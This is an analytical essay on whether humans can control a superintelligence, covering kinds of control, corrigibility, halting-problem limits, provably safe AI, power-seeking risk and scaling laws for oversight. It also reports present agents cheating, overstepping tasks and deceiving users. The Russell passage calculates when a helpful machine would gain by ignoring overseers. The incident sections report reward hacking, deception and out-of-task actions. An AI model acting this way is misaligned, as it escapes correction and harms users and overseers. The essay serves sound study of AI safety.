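The historian Benjamin Breen reached a similar view from his own experiments with AI. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), he lists conditions under which the models do best, including problems that experts have already identified and data that is already digital. He thinks the most important condition is that someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution.

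Easy checking could produce this pattern in two ways. It removes the wait for experiments, so thinking becomes the binding limit, as premise 1 requires. It also makes AI easier to train, because a computer can grade millions of attempts and developers can reinforce the successful ones. Success in mathematics, including the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the matrix multiplication result, fits both explanations. AI's weaker record elsewhere might therefore mean that intelligence is not the binding limit there, or that today's AI is not yet intelligent enough in the relevant way.

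Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Williams thinks the ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and imagines models that solve the hardest problems but struggle to plan a wedding. The wedding example fits Yudkowsky's view too, because nobody can definitely test a wedding plan in advance. Medicine is a harder case for both views, because its tests give definite results but take a long time.

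In medicine, the share of drugs that succeed would be better evidence of whether AI has lifted a limit than the speed of any one trial. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often because they don't work well enough or turn out to be unsafe. If AI chose drugs so well that half succeeded, the same number of trials would yield five times as many medicines, even if each trial took as long as before. That would show that an intellectual limit, our ability to choose the right drugs, had been holding medicine back. Rentosertib is only one drug, so it can't show whether the success rate has changed.

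The slow fields may also be slow for reasons that have little to do with either explanation:

- AI may be too new. The models that solved the problems of autumn 2026 had existed for only months, so no drug they designed could have reached Phase III. On this view, the slow fields should catch up after a delay.
- Few people may be using it well. In that case, hospitals and companies that adopt AI thoroughly should pull ahead of similar ones that don't.
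- The measurements may be poor. Careful studies of particular tasks should then find gains that national statistics miss.

If productivity growth stays near its usual rate for the next few years, any of the three could explain it, and so could a limit on the economy other than intelligence. The case for such a limit would be stronger if good measurements still showed little improvement among thorough adopters of AI after several years. A drug that an AI model proposed in late 2026 would have Phase II results in about 2031 if it took as long as rentosertib did.

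## What kinds of control does the argument need?

"If we can control it" could mean at least six things:

- Containment: the system can affect the world only through channels that people have chosen.
- Correction and shutdown: people can change the system or stop it after it has started.
- Obedience to instructions: the system does what the words of a command say.
- Obedience to what was meant: the system does what the person giving the command had in mind.
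- Alignment with deeper values: the system aims at what people would want on reflection, including things nobody has asked for.
- Collective control: the public can limit and replace whoever gives the orders.

A system can be under control in one of these senses but not another. A computer sealed in a vault is contained but may ignore every instruction. A system that obeys its owner perfectly may be outside everyone else's control.

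### Limiting a system or shaping its aims

Bostrom divides methods of controlling a superintelligence into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists four of his methods in each class. The table applies them to a system for curing cancer.

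| Class | Method | What it could mean for a cancer system |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | It has no network connection and communicates only with a few researchers |
| Capability control | Incentives | It depends on rewards that people give it for good results |
| Capability control | Stunting | It runs on slow hardware or learns from poor data |
| Capability control | Tripwires | It shuts down automatically if it tries to order materials for a virus |
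| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Its programmers give it rules, such as never harming a patient |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | It learns to stay within narrow limits, such as analysing tumour samples |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | It follows a procedure for finding better moral rules than its makers have |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Its makers start with a benign mind, such as a person's, and add intelligence |

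Limits that stop a system from doing harm may also stop it from doing good. Motivation selection leaves the system's abilities intact, but safety then depends on developers choosing the right aims and on the system having them. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is a temporary measure at best. He thinks developers would probably have to build in the right motives before putting the system to use.

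Yampolskiy also distinguishes four ways a system might respond to a command, using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop.
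- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command. It stops at the gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

The car's judgment replaces more of the passenger's at each step from explicit to delegated control. That can be convenient, but driving on to the rest stop is the wrong choice if the passenger has just seen smoke coming from the engine. The four categories also leave out whether the passenger can overrule the car. Any of the four cars could have a brake pedal, but the passenger needs it most under delegated control.

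### One request under six kinds of control

Suppose someone asks a superintelligence to "end deaths from cancer". The consequences depend on which kind of control people have.

| Kind of control | What the system may do | What people must be able to check | How much of the gain survives | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Answer questions from a sealed computer | Each answer, before using it | Better ideas, which people test at their own speed | A harmful answer looks like a cure |
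| Correction and shutdown | Run laboratories and trials until someone stops it | Signs of trouble, early enough to act | Most of it, if people rarely need to step in | People notice too late |
| Obedience to instructions | Anything the words allow | The wording of the request | A lot, but only if the wording is right | It meets the request in a terrible way |
| Obedience to what was meant | Anything the requester would accept | Whether it has understood the requester | Nearly all | The requester means harm |
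| Alignment with deeper values | Anything it judges good for people | The system's aims | Possibly more than anyone asked for | Its values are wrong and nobody can overrule it |
| Collective control | Anything an accountable body permits | Who gives the orders, and for whose benefit | Depends on the body's decisions | The body is slow, mistaken or corrupt |

Alfonseca and colleagues point out that complete isolation could mean giving up the enormous benefits of a superintelligence. A contained system that is allowed to answer questions would preserve some of them, since it could still propose drugs. But the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky argues, in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, that biology's complexity, poor data and misaligned incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does. If she is right, containment especially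 limits the search for cures, because it keeps the system away from the patients and laboratories that could supply better data.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) divides the power to correct an AI agent into three abilities: setting bounds on what it will do, stopping it while it is acting, and reversing what it has done. In the incidents the paper examines, users often had no option between running the system fully and not running it at all. The design-software company Figma, for instance, responded to one failure by disabling its Make Design feature. People can undo an action only if the system kept whatever they need to reverse it. If a cancer system has given ten thousand patients a faulty gene therapy, shutting it down protects future patients but doesn't help those already treated. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work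 against irreversible actions.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people also need enough information to recognise a problem and enough time to respond. Even then, an organisation may still have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to continue essential services without it. Hospitals that relied on the system for all their cancer care would be in that position.

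Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that a machine has a reason to be corrigible if it is trying to help people and is unsure what they want. Suppose it has a treatment ready whose value to people, U, is uncertain. Using the treatment without asking has an expected value of E[U], and switching itself off has a value of zero. If it defers to a person who approves the treatment only when U is positive, the expected value is

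E[max(U, 0)]

which is never lower than either alternative. Say the machine thinks there is a 90% chance that U is 100 and a 10% chance that it is −500. Acting without asking is worth 90 − 50 = 40 on average, while deferring is worth 90, because the person blocks the harmful case.

That result depends on the person being a good judge. If people approve harmful treatments and reject good ones with the same error rate e, deferring is worth 90(1 − e) − 50e. Once e exceeds about 36%, this falls below 40, the expected value of ignoring the overseers, and a helpful machine would do better on average by ignoring them. This reason for being corrigible is therefore weakest on the questions people understand least. A machine that is certain of U also gains nothing by deferring, even if its certainty is mistaken.

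Literal obedience fails in a different way. A system told to ensure that nobody dies of cancer would succeed if everyone died of something else first, or if doctors recorded another cause of death. In Russell's version, recounted in MindStudio's *Stuart Russell's Cancer Cure Thought Experiment*, the system might experiment on millions of people because that is the fastest way to find a cure. He compares the problem to stories in which people use a genie's third wish to undo the first two. A literal system is therefore much safer when people also keep the power to correct it.

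If a system does what people mean, they don't have to word their requests perfectly, but the system has to work out their intentions from what they say and do. Russell notes that a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. It might similarly conclude that smokers want lung cancer. He also worries that a machine could gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. For the cancer request, that might mean persuading people to mind such deaths less.

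Alignment with deeper values has a more exact definition, which Yampolskiy quotes from the researcher Gordon Worley. Let U_H be the value that people place on an outcome and U_A the value that the system places on it. The system is aligned over a set of outcomes if, for every pair x and y,

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y)

In other words, whenever people value y at least as much as x, so does the system. This definition is weaker than it looks, because a system indifferent between all outcomes would meet it and yet have no reason to cure anyone. The definition also assumes that people have one consistent set of preferences, although some would welcome compulsory cancer screening and others would object.

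The definition doesn't require that anyone can stop the system, either. In *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre treats control and alignment as separate. He defines meaningful human control as people's ability to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. A perfectly aligned system could fail all of these tests. It might postpone the cancer request because it judged malaria more important, and even if it was right, the people who made the request would not be in control.

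Collective control concerns the people who give the orders. A company's system could cure cancer exactly as asked, and the company could still sell the cure only to the rich. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, whether or not a system ever escapes control.

### The cost of approval

Human approval can make a system safer, but it takes time. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences one working day for every fifty that their rapidly expanding company goes through.

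A simple formula shows what such an executive would cost the company. Suppose AI does a piece of work s times as fast as a person would, and checking it takes a person a fraction c of the time the whole job would have taken. If all the work needs checking before the next piece can start, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1/s + c)

With s = 50, the speed-up is almost 48 if checking takes a thousandth as long as doing the work without AI. If checking takes a tenth as long, the speed-up falls to about 8, and even infinitely fast AI could raise it only to 10. If checking takes just as long as doing the work without AI, the AI saves no time.

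How much approval slows research also depends on what people are approving. A committee that takes a week to approve a 12-week drug trial adds only 8% to its length. If the same committee took a week to approve a one-minute computer test, the test would take about 10,000 times as long. Requiring approval therefore adds proportionally much less time to the slow parts of cancer research than to the fast ones.

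Luuk's simulations showed that authorisation delays greatly reduce a superintelligent agent's advantage, because an agent that rarely wastes time on bad hypotheses loses proportionally more when it has to wait for permission. Luuk regards this slowing as useful, and recommends that developers let AI systems only give advice by default and require independent approvals for critical actions, some of them through physical hardware. These measures would slow helpful systems as well as dangerous ones.

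Understanding is a separate problem from speed. If people approve only the plans they understand, the system can't use any idea that is beyond them, and much of the intellectual limit it was supposed to remove stays in place. If they approve plans they don't understand, the outcome depends on the system's motives, and the approval adds little safety.

Overworked people tend to approve what they don't understand. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive too many requests may start approving them without proper checks. They could also end up in a "moral crumple zone", blamed for outcomes they had little control over. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), people at the leading AI companies review only a small share of what AI agents do, usually after other AI agents have reviewed it.

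*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the share of AI output that people can check will shrink towards zero, because adding computers increases AI labour but not human attention. If AI output doubled every year and the amount people could check stayed constant, reviewers who could check all of it today could check only about a thousandth of that year's output in ten years.

People can make oversight less demanding by checking only the points where the system's work takes effect. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote the code and did much of the technical review. The human operator decided what went into the live product and kept the agents from accessing its data, but didn't inspect every line of code. Similarly, a cancer system could run any number of simulations while people decided what entered a patient's body.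 In the software project, the operator still had to know what evidence each automated review had used and what conclusions its result justified, and those reviews were sometimes unreliable.

Another approach is to give people fewer options. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a large study by Straitouri and colleagues in which an AI narrowed a person's choices to a carefully selected set. The combination did better than either the person or the AI alone. This works well if the AI is designed to help and does so, but a system with other aims could leave out options that conflict with them.

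### When checking is easier than solving

If people could check answers far more easily than they could find them, c would be close to zero and the trade-off would be much milder. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A sudoku puzzle can take a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a completed grid. Teams of engineers need years to code a site like Instagram, but a visitor can soon tell whether it works.

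The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. Computers checked every step, so it didn't matter what Claude's motives were or whether anyone understood the argument. People got a result they couldn't reach before and kept full control over whether to accept it.

AI can also help with the checking. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, explains in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program. But if a second AI points out a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue about a difficult question and narrow their disagreement until a much weaker judge can settle it. For example, a dispute over a cancer drug's safety might narrow to whether one blood test in one trial was abnormal.

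Experiments with human judges have been less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that compared structured AI assistance with simply consulting an AI model. Structured assistance gave judges no overall advantage in either study, although the second recruited more committed participants and let them search the internet freely. The model was already very accurate, leaving little room for improvement, so the result doesn't show that such assistance would fail on harder questions. A system can also mislead a judge without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how people interpret it.

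Checking is also harder when there is no short test for success. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) argues that AI is most useful for such tasks, including unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments, and that checking them takes nearly as much competence as doing them. Even in mathematics, undergraduates can be poor at judging whether a proof is valid, because they may rely on its format or apparent authority instead of its logic. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because it was written in a language that a computer could check.

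Long-term plans are even harder to check. Suppose the cancer system proposes editing the genes of embryos so that the next generation rarely gets tumours. A computer can check whether the edits match the system's description, but it would take fifty years to observe whether they cause some other disease at the age of fifty. People could try to work this out sooner by reasoning, but they would need to understand the biology about as well as the system does.

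A second AI could look for flaws in the plan, and people could investigate any that it found. A report of no flaws would be reassuring only if the AI would have found and reported any that existed. Two checkers that each miss 10% of serious flaws will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same flaws. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that using AI to check AI can make oversight look stable while shared errors accumulate.

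People could also reject every plan they can't check and ask for a simpler one. This policy is sensible, and for cancer it might preserve a lot of the gain, since people can test an ordinary drug in a clinical trial without fully understanding how the system designed it. But they would have to give up any plan whose benefits the system can't demonstrate to them.

### What the two premises require

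Premise 4 requires that people be able to correct the system and shut it down, even if its motives are bad. It also requires the system to do what people mean, at least well enough for them to use it. Containment can help while people test a system, but permanent containment would give up much of what Tegmark promises.

How much more premise 4 requires depends on how much of the gain people want. For proofs, and for drugs that can be tested in trials, good checks can greatly reduce the need to trust the system. To get the full benefit of long-term plans that they can't evaluate, people would also have to rely on the system's motives. Whether people could achieve either kind of control over a more capable system is a separate question.

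Premise 4 doesn't strictly include alignment with deeper values. A benevolent system under delegated control might cure cancer without anyone being able to direct or stop it. People would benefit, but depending on its benevolence would give them comfort more than the power implied by Tegmark's phrase "empowerment moment". Russell worries that they could become "progressively enfeebled" as machines took over managing civilisation.

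Premise 5, that the gains reach humanity, requires collective control over whoever gives the orders. Obedience can't replace that control, because a more obedient system is also more useful to a bad ruler or company. Alignment with deeper values could help, since such a system might refuse an order to withhold a cancer cure from its owner's enemies. But then the owner wouldn't fully control it. Developers would have to decide which orders a system should refuse and who should be able to overrule a refusal.

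## Can people control a system more capable than they are?

People would want to check a superintelligence's program before running it, and not run it if it would do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it would do harm. Their theorem would refute premise 4 if that premise required a procedure that works for every program.

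### What the halting problem rules out

The proof builds on Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker, which could look at any program and its input and say correctly whether running it would harm people. Now take any program T and any input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I inside the computer, where it can't affect anything outside.
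2. If T finishes, carry out some action that harms people.

The new program does harm if and only if T stops, so a perfect harm checker could be used to find out whether T stops. Since T can be any program and I any input, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So there can be no perfect harm checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program a computer can run and could take at least one harmful action. They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. One such question is whether a program is intelligent, so they warn that people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived.

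The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that blocks every program it can't classify as harmful or harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues count a system as containable only if the control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and allows it to run otherwise. The more cautious checker would never let a harmful program through, but it would have to block some harmless ones. The theorem doesn't show how many, or whether they would include any that people want to run.

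Engineers can also restrict how they write a program to make it easy to check, as they do for aircraft software. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took some 200,000 lines and many years of work. Long proofs now take much less work because of AI.

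Alfonseca and colleagues considered this reply in 2016 and rejected it. They argued that proofs of this kind work only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligence would use powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They thought people couldn't accept the restrictions if they wanted help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This is a serious practical objection, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. It also assumes that people would have to verify the whole system, when verifying its output would be enough for some purposes.

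Their example of a hard case has since become easier. A "busy beaver" is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. In 1989 two programmers found the record holder with five internal states, which stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2016 nobody knew whether about 40 other five-state programs would ever stop, so nobody could be sure the 1989 program was the champion. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof, even though no general method for finding busy beavers can exist.

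Alfonseca and colleagues' result means that no AI can guarantee, for every other AI, that the risk of catastrophe is zero. But they point out that people run billions of programs every day with no guarantee that any of them is absolutely safe, and that computability theory can't settle whether a superintelligence could be safe in the same practical sense.

### Systems that come with a proof

Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a way around the theorem in *Provably safe systems* (2023). People would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet stated requirements, rather than trying to judge any program they are given. As with the Riemann proof, they wouldn't have to trust the AI that found the proof, because even a superintelligence can't write a valid proof of a false statement. The program that checks the proof can also be short enough for people to understand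 completely.

Today's AI models are enormous tables of numbers that nobody knows how to verify directly. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that AI could extract what a model has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to reason about. They also propose hardware that runs only programs that come with a valid proof.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro and Russell, generalised the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right. The proof may show only that the chance of a violation is below some small number.

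A pump that delivers a drug into a patient's blood shows how the parts fit together. Let C be the drug's concentration, u the rate at which the pump delivers it, V the volume it spreads through and k the fraction that the body clears each hour. A simple world model is

dC/dt = u/V − kC

Suppose V is 40 litres, k is 0.1 and the specification is that C must never exceed 5 milligrams per litre. If the pump can't deliver more than 20 milligrams an hour, the drug adds at most 20/40 = 0.5 to the concentration each hour. When C reaches 5, the body removes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 each hour, so the concentration can't rise further. This proves that the pump meets the specification even if a hostile superintelligence chooses the dose from moment to moment, provided a simple device enforces the cap.

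But the proof applies to the equation, and a real patient may not match it. If someone's failing kidneys clear only 5% of the drug an hour, the same pump can raise the concentration to 10, twice the limit. A cautious engineer could set the cap for the slowest clearance anyone expects. If that is 2.5% an hour, the cap would be 5 milligrams an hour, and an ordinary patient's concentration would never get above 1.25, which might be too low to work. People who know less about the world therefore have to give up more benefit to get the same guarantee.

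The specification can fail too. A limit on drug concentration doesn't cover an allergy, or a pump connected to the wrong patient. Programmers can add these cases, but nobody has a complete list of harms, and people disagree about some of them, such as whether a policy does harm if it makes most people richer and some people unemployed. A system that advises governments would need an answer to that question, and a world model that predicts how millions of people will react.

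A capable system also makes errors in the model more dangerous. Suppose one plan in a million scores very well in the model but would be disastrous in reality. A person picking at random would almost certainly avoid it, but a system that searches all million plans for the highest score may well choose it, because the error inflates its score.

Given these objections, the proposal is strongest for mathematics, software and machines whose physics is well understood. A superintelligence restricted to such work could still be very valuable. In medicine, politics and most of the physical world, a proof could cover at most part of the problem, such as the cap on the pump, and people would need some other reason to trust the rest.

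### Why control might fail by default

Without a proof, people depend partly on what the system is trying to do. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out in steps how a system's aims could lead to disaster. He considers systems that are better than people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand their own situation well enough to see what power would let them do. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system could seek them without being designed to. Carlsmith gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

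| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
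| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Tegmark is discussing what happens if people build superintelligence, so he takes the first two steps for granted. If both steps are certain, multiplying the other four probabilities gives about 10%.

The numbers are judgments, and small changes to several of them can change the result a lot. Putting 90% on each of the third, fourth and fifth steps would raise that 10% to 69%, while putting 20% on each would lower it to less than 1%. The chain is more useful for showing where people disagree than for calculating a final probability. For example, Yoshua Bengio proposes AI without goals of its own, which would avoid the kind of system the argument is about.

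Researchers at MIRI would put the probability of disaster far higher, for reasons that Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, give in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust billions of numbers in an AI until its behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing its aims into it, and many aims could produce that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. They argue that a system with an unintended aim would have reason to stop people from changing that aim, and that a superintelligence would succeed.

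They also argue that developers would get only one real attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a superintelligence that escaped control might leave nobody able to fix the mistake. Methods that worked on systems too weak to resist would have to work the first time on a system that could.

The comparison with evolution supports the claim that training can produce unintended aims, but it is weaker evidence that developers couldn't notice and correct those aims. Evolution works without foresight or any inspection of brains, while developers can test a model in thousands of situations, study its internal workings and train it again. How much that helps depends on whether they can tell a model with the right aims from one that only behaves as if it had them.

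Aguirre argues that control would fail even if developers solved that problem. He gives three reasons in *Control Inversion* (2025), the paper that defines meaningful human control. First, controlling a system sets people against it, and he thinks a faster system that is better at strategy would overcome whatever limits they set at the start. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would think too fast and in too much depth for people to direct it meaningfully. Third, competition between companies and countries would push them to delegate more and weaken their controls. Aguirre concludes that superintelligent agents would absorb power from their makers instead of giving it to them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that the paper "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety".

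These arguments aren't equally strong. The first assumes a conflict, which good alignment might prevent. The second depends on Aguirre's demanding definition of control, which requires that people be able to understand the system as well as stop it. The owner of the drug pump doesn't understand how a superintelligence chooses the doses, but still controls the maximum amount the patient can receive. People could keep that kind of control over particular actions while no longer really understanding the system's overall plans. The competition argument doesn't depend on what superintelligence is like, and it also applies to weaker systems.

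### The optimists' replies

Some optimists doubt that a misaligned system would fight people. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from evolutionary biology and game theory that powerful agents often settle into arrangements in which neither destroys or subjugates the other.

A simple calculation shows when that is likely. Suppose a system could fight for the whole of some resource, worth 100, with a probability p of winning and a cost c, or could accept a share s in peace. Fighting pays only if

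100p − c > s

If the total at stake is worth 100, and the system has a 60% chance of winning but would lose 20 by fighting, then fighting is worth 40 and it would do better to accept half. With a 99% chance of winning and a loss of only 1, fighting is worth 98, and the system would reject any share below that. The reply therefore works best while people can still inflict substantial losses in a fight. It is much weaker against a true superintelligence, unless the system cares about people or still needs them for something.

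A more common reply is that people don't have to control a superintelligence directly. They could align a system slightly more capable than themselves, use it to help align a slightly more capable one, and so on, so that each overseer would face only a small gap in capability. AI could also do most of the alignment research, and developers could learn from the failures of weaker systems while those failures were still harmless. OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in 2023, when it set up a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person. The company disbanded the team in 2024, but researchers at several laboratories still work on such methods.

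Yudkowsky and Soares's point about having one attempt applies here too. However small the steps are, one of them leads from systems that couldn't take control to one that could. Small steps make it more likely that what worked before will work again, but they don't make a failure at that point any easier to repair. An overseer with a subtle flaw might also approve a successor with the same flaw, passing the error down the chain.

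### What happens to oversight as the gap grows

Tegmark has helped to measure how well this plan might work. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a study he co-wrote, had AI models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and an overseer tries to prevent it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly against them.
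- In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds and has to choose the correct one.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another inspects the code for it.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI that wants to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor, while a third narrates the story and decides who won.

They rated each model's skill in both roles with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. If the overseer's score is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

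1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal scores, the overseer has a 50% chance of winning, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11. The study measured general ability using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. It fitted lines to show how skill at each game rises with general ability.

The lines let them estimate what would happen in a chain, where each overseer that succeeds makes the next model trustworthy enough to become an overseer itself. Every step has to succeed. Using more steps makes each gap smaller but adds another chance to fail. Suppose general ability helps both sides equally, the first overseer is Δ points below the final system, and overseers have a head start of a points over an opponent of the same general ability. With n equal steps, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

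[1 + 10^((Δ/n − a)/400)]^(−n)

The table compares a single step with the best number of steps.

| Overseer's head start | Gap of 400: one step | Gap of 400: best chain | Gap of 1,200: one step | Gap of 1,200: best chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9% (1 step) | 0.1% | 0.1% (1 step) |
| 400 | 50% | 58% (2 steps) | 1% | 19% (6 steps) |
| 800 | 91% | 94% (2 steps) | 9% | 83% (7 steps) |

The optimists' plan can work very well, but only where overseeing is much easier than evading oversight. If the overseer has a head start of 800 points, splitting the capability gap into seven small steps raises the chance of successful oversight from 9% to 83%. With no head start, splitting the gap lowers that chance. A chain of AI helpers can't replace this advantage, which in mathematics comes from answers being easy to check.

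In the actual games, Engels and colleagues estimated the following success rates for the best chain when the final system was 400 points above the first overseer.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters don't |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improve, overseers faster |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides improve, attackers faster |
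| Wargames | 9.4% | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly do |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In the other games, an overseer acting at random would almost never win. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens, but Debate levels off at about 50%, which means the judge contributes almost nothing.

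These failure rates are far above what people accept from other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues note that American standards call for fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft, and less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core.

But the study tested models in games rather than in deployed systems. The models were told to deceive, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping. Stronger models did better at Backdoor Code mainly because their programs worked more often, not because their tricks were harder to spot. The calculation also treats each step as independent, although an error at one step could make the next more or less likely to fail. And the study used models from 2025 or earlier, which are weak by the standards of late 2026. Its evidence that success depends heavily on the task seems more reliable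 than any of the four percentages.

How much a low success rate matters also depends on what the overseer has to catch. An overseer who notices only 10% of violations has an 88% chance of noticing at least one of 20 separate ones, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. That may be enough to expose a system that keeps cheating on small tasks, but a 10% detection rate gives little protection against a system that behaves perfectly until it can do something irreversible.

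Engels and colleagues also consider how the risk would build up. If each new generation brings a probability p of permanently losing control, and a new one arrives every τ years, the time until the chance of still being in control drops to a half is

τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

With a new generation every year, this is 6.6 years if p is 10% and 69 years if p is 1%. A method that usually works could therefore still fail before long if people had to rely on it repeatedly. Nobody knows p. According to Engels and colleagues, Turing and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thought it was high enough to make loss of control the default outcome, Amodei has put it at roughly 10% to 20%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible.

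### How present models behave

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Tests of how often agents cheat have given more mixed results. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here means exploiting a shortcut that looks like success, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's website with others from the same test reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

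| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%), but they are far too narrow to explain the difference between the top and the bottom of the table.

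That difference is encouraging for premise 4 in one respect. If GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models, cheats least, then cheating isn't an unavoidable result of making models more capable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all its capability evaluations. But CyberScoop reports that more capable models were no more likely to cheat than others, and that the researchers blame the way developers train the models. If the researchers are right, developers can do something about the cheating.

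Cheating could become more dangerous even if its rate stayed constant. An agent that cheats in 1% of its tasks cheats ten times a day if it does 1,000 tasks daily, and 10,000 times if it does a million. Each case may also do more harm as the agent becomes more capable and its work more important. Asking the models about their conduct is of limited help. CyberScoop reports that they often failed to recognise that they were cheating, and that fewer than half said it was wrong when a user challenged them.

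Some incidents have gone beyond cheating. AISI acknowledged in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people that was outside their task. It was one of several such incidents in the sector. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened its controls.

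*Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents overstepped their instructions. In 25 of them the agent also deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. These agents also appear to be far from able to survive a determined effort to shut them down.

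### From present models to superintelligence

People can therefore still stop today's agents when they go wrong, partly because the agents aren't capable enough to prevent it. This evidence will lose its value as agents improve. Low rates of cheating might be better evidence about more capable agents, if those rates reflect what a model is trying to do and not just what it can do without being caught.

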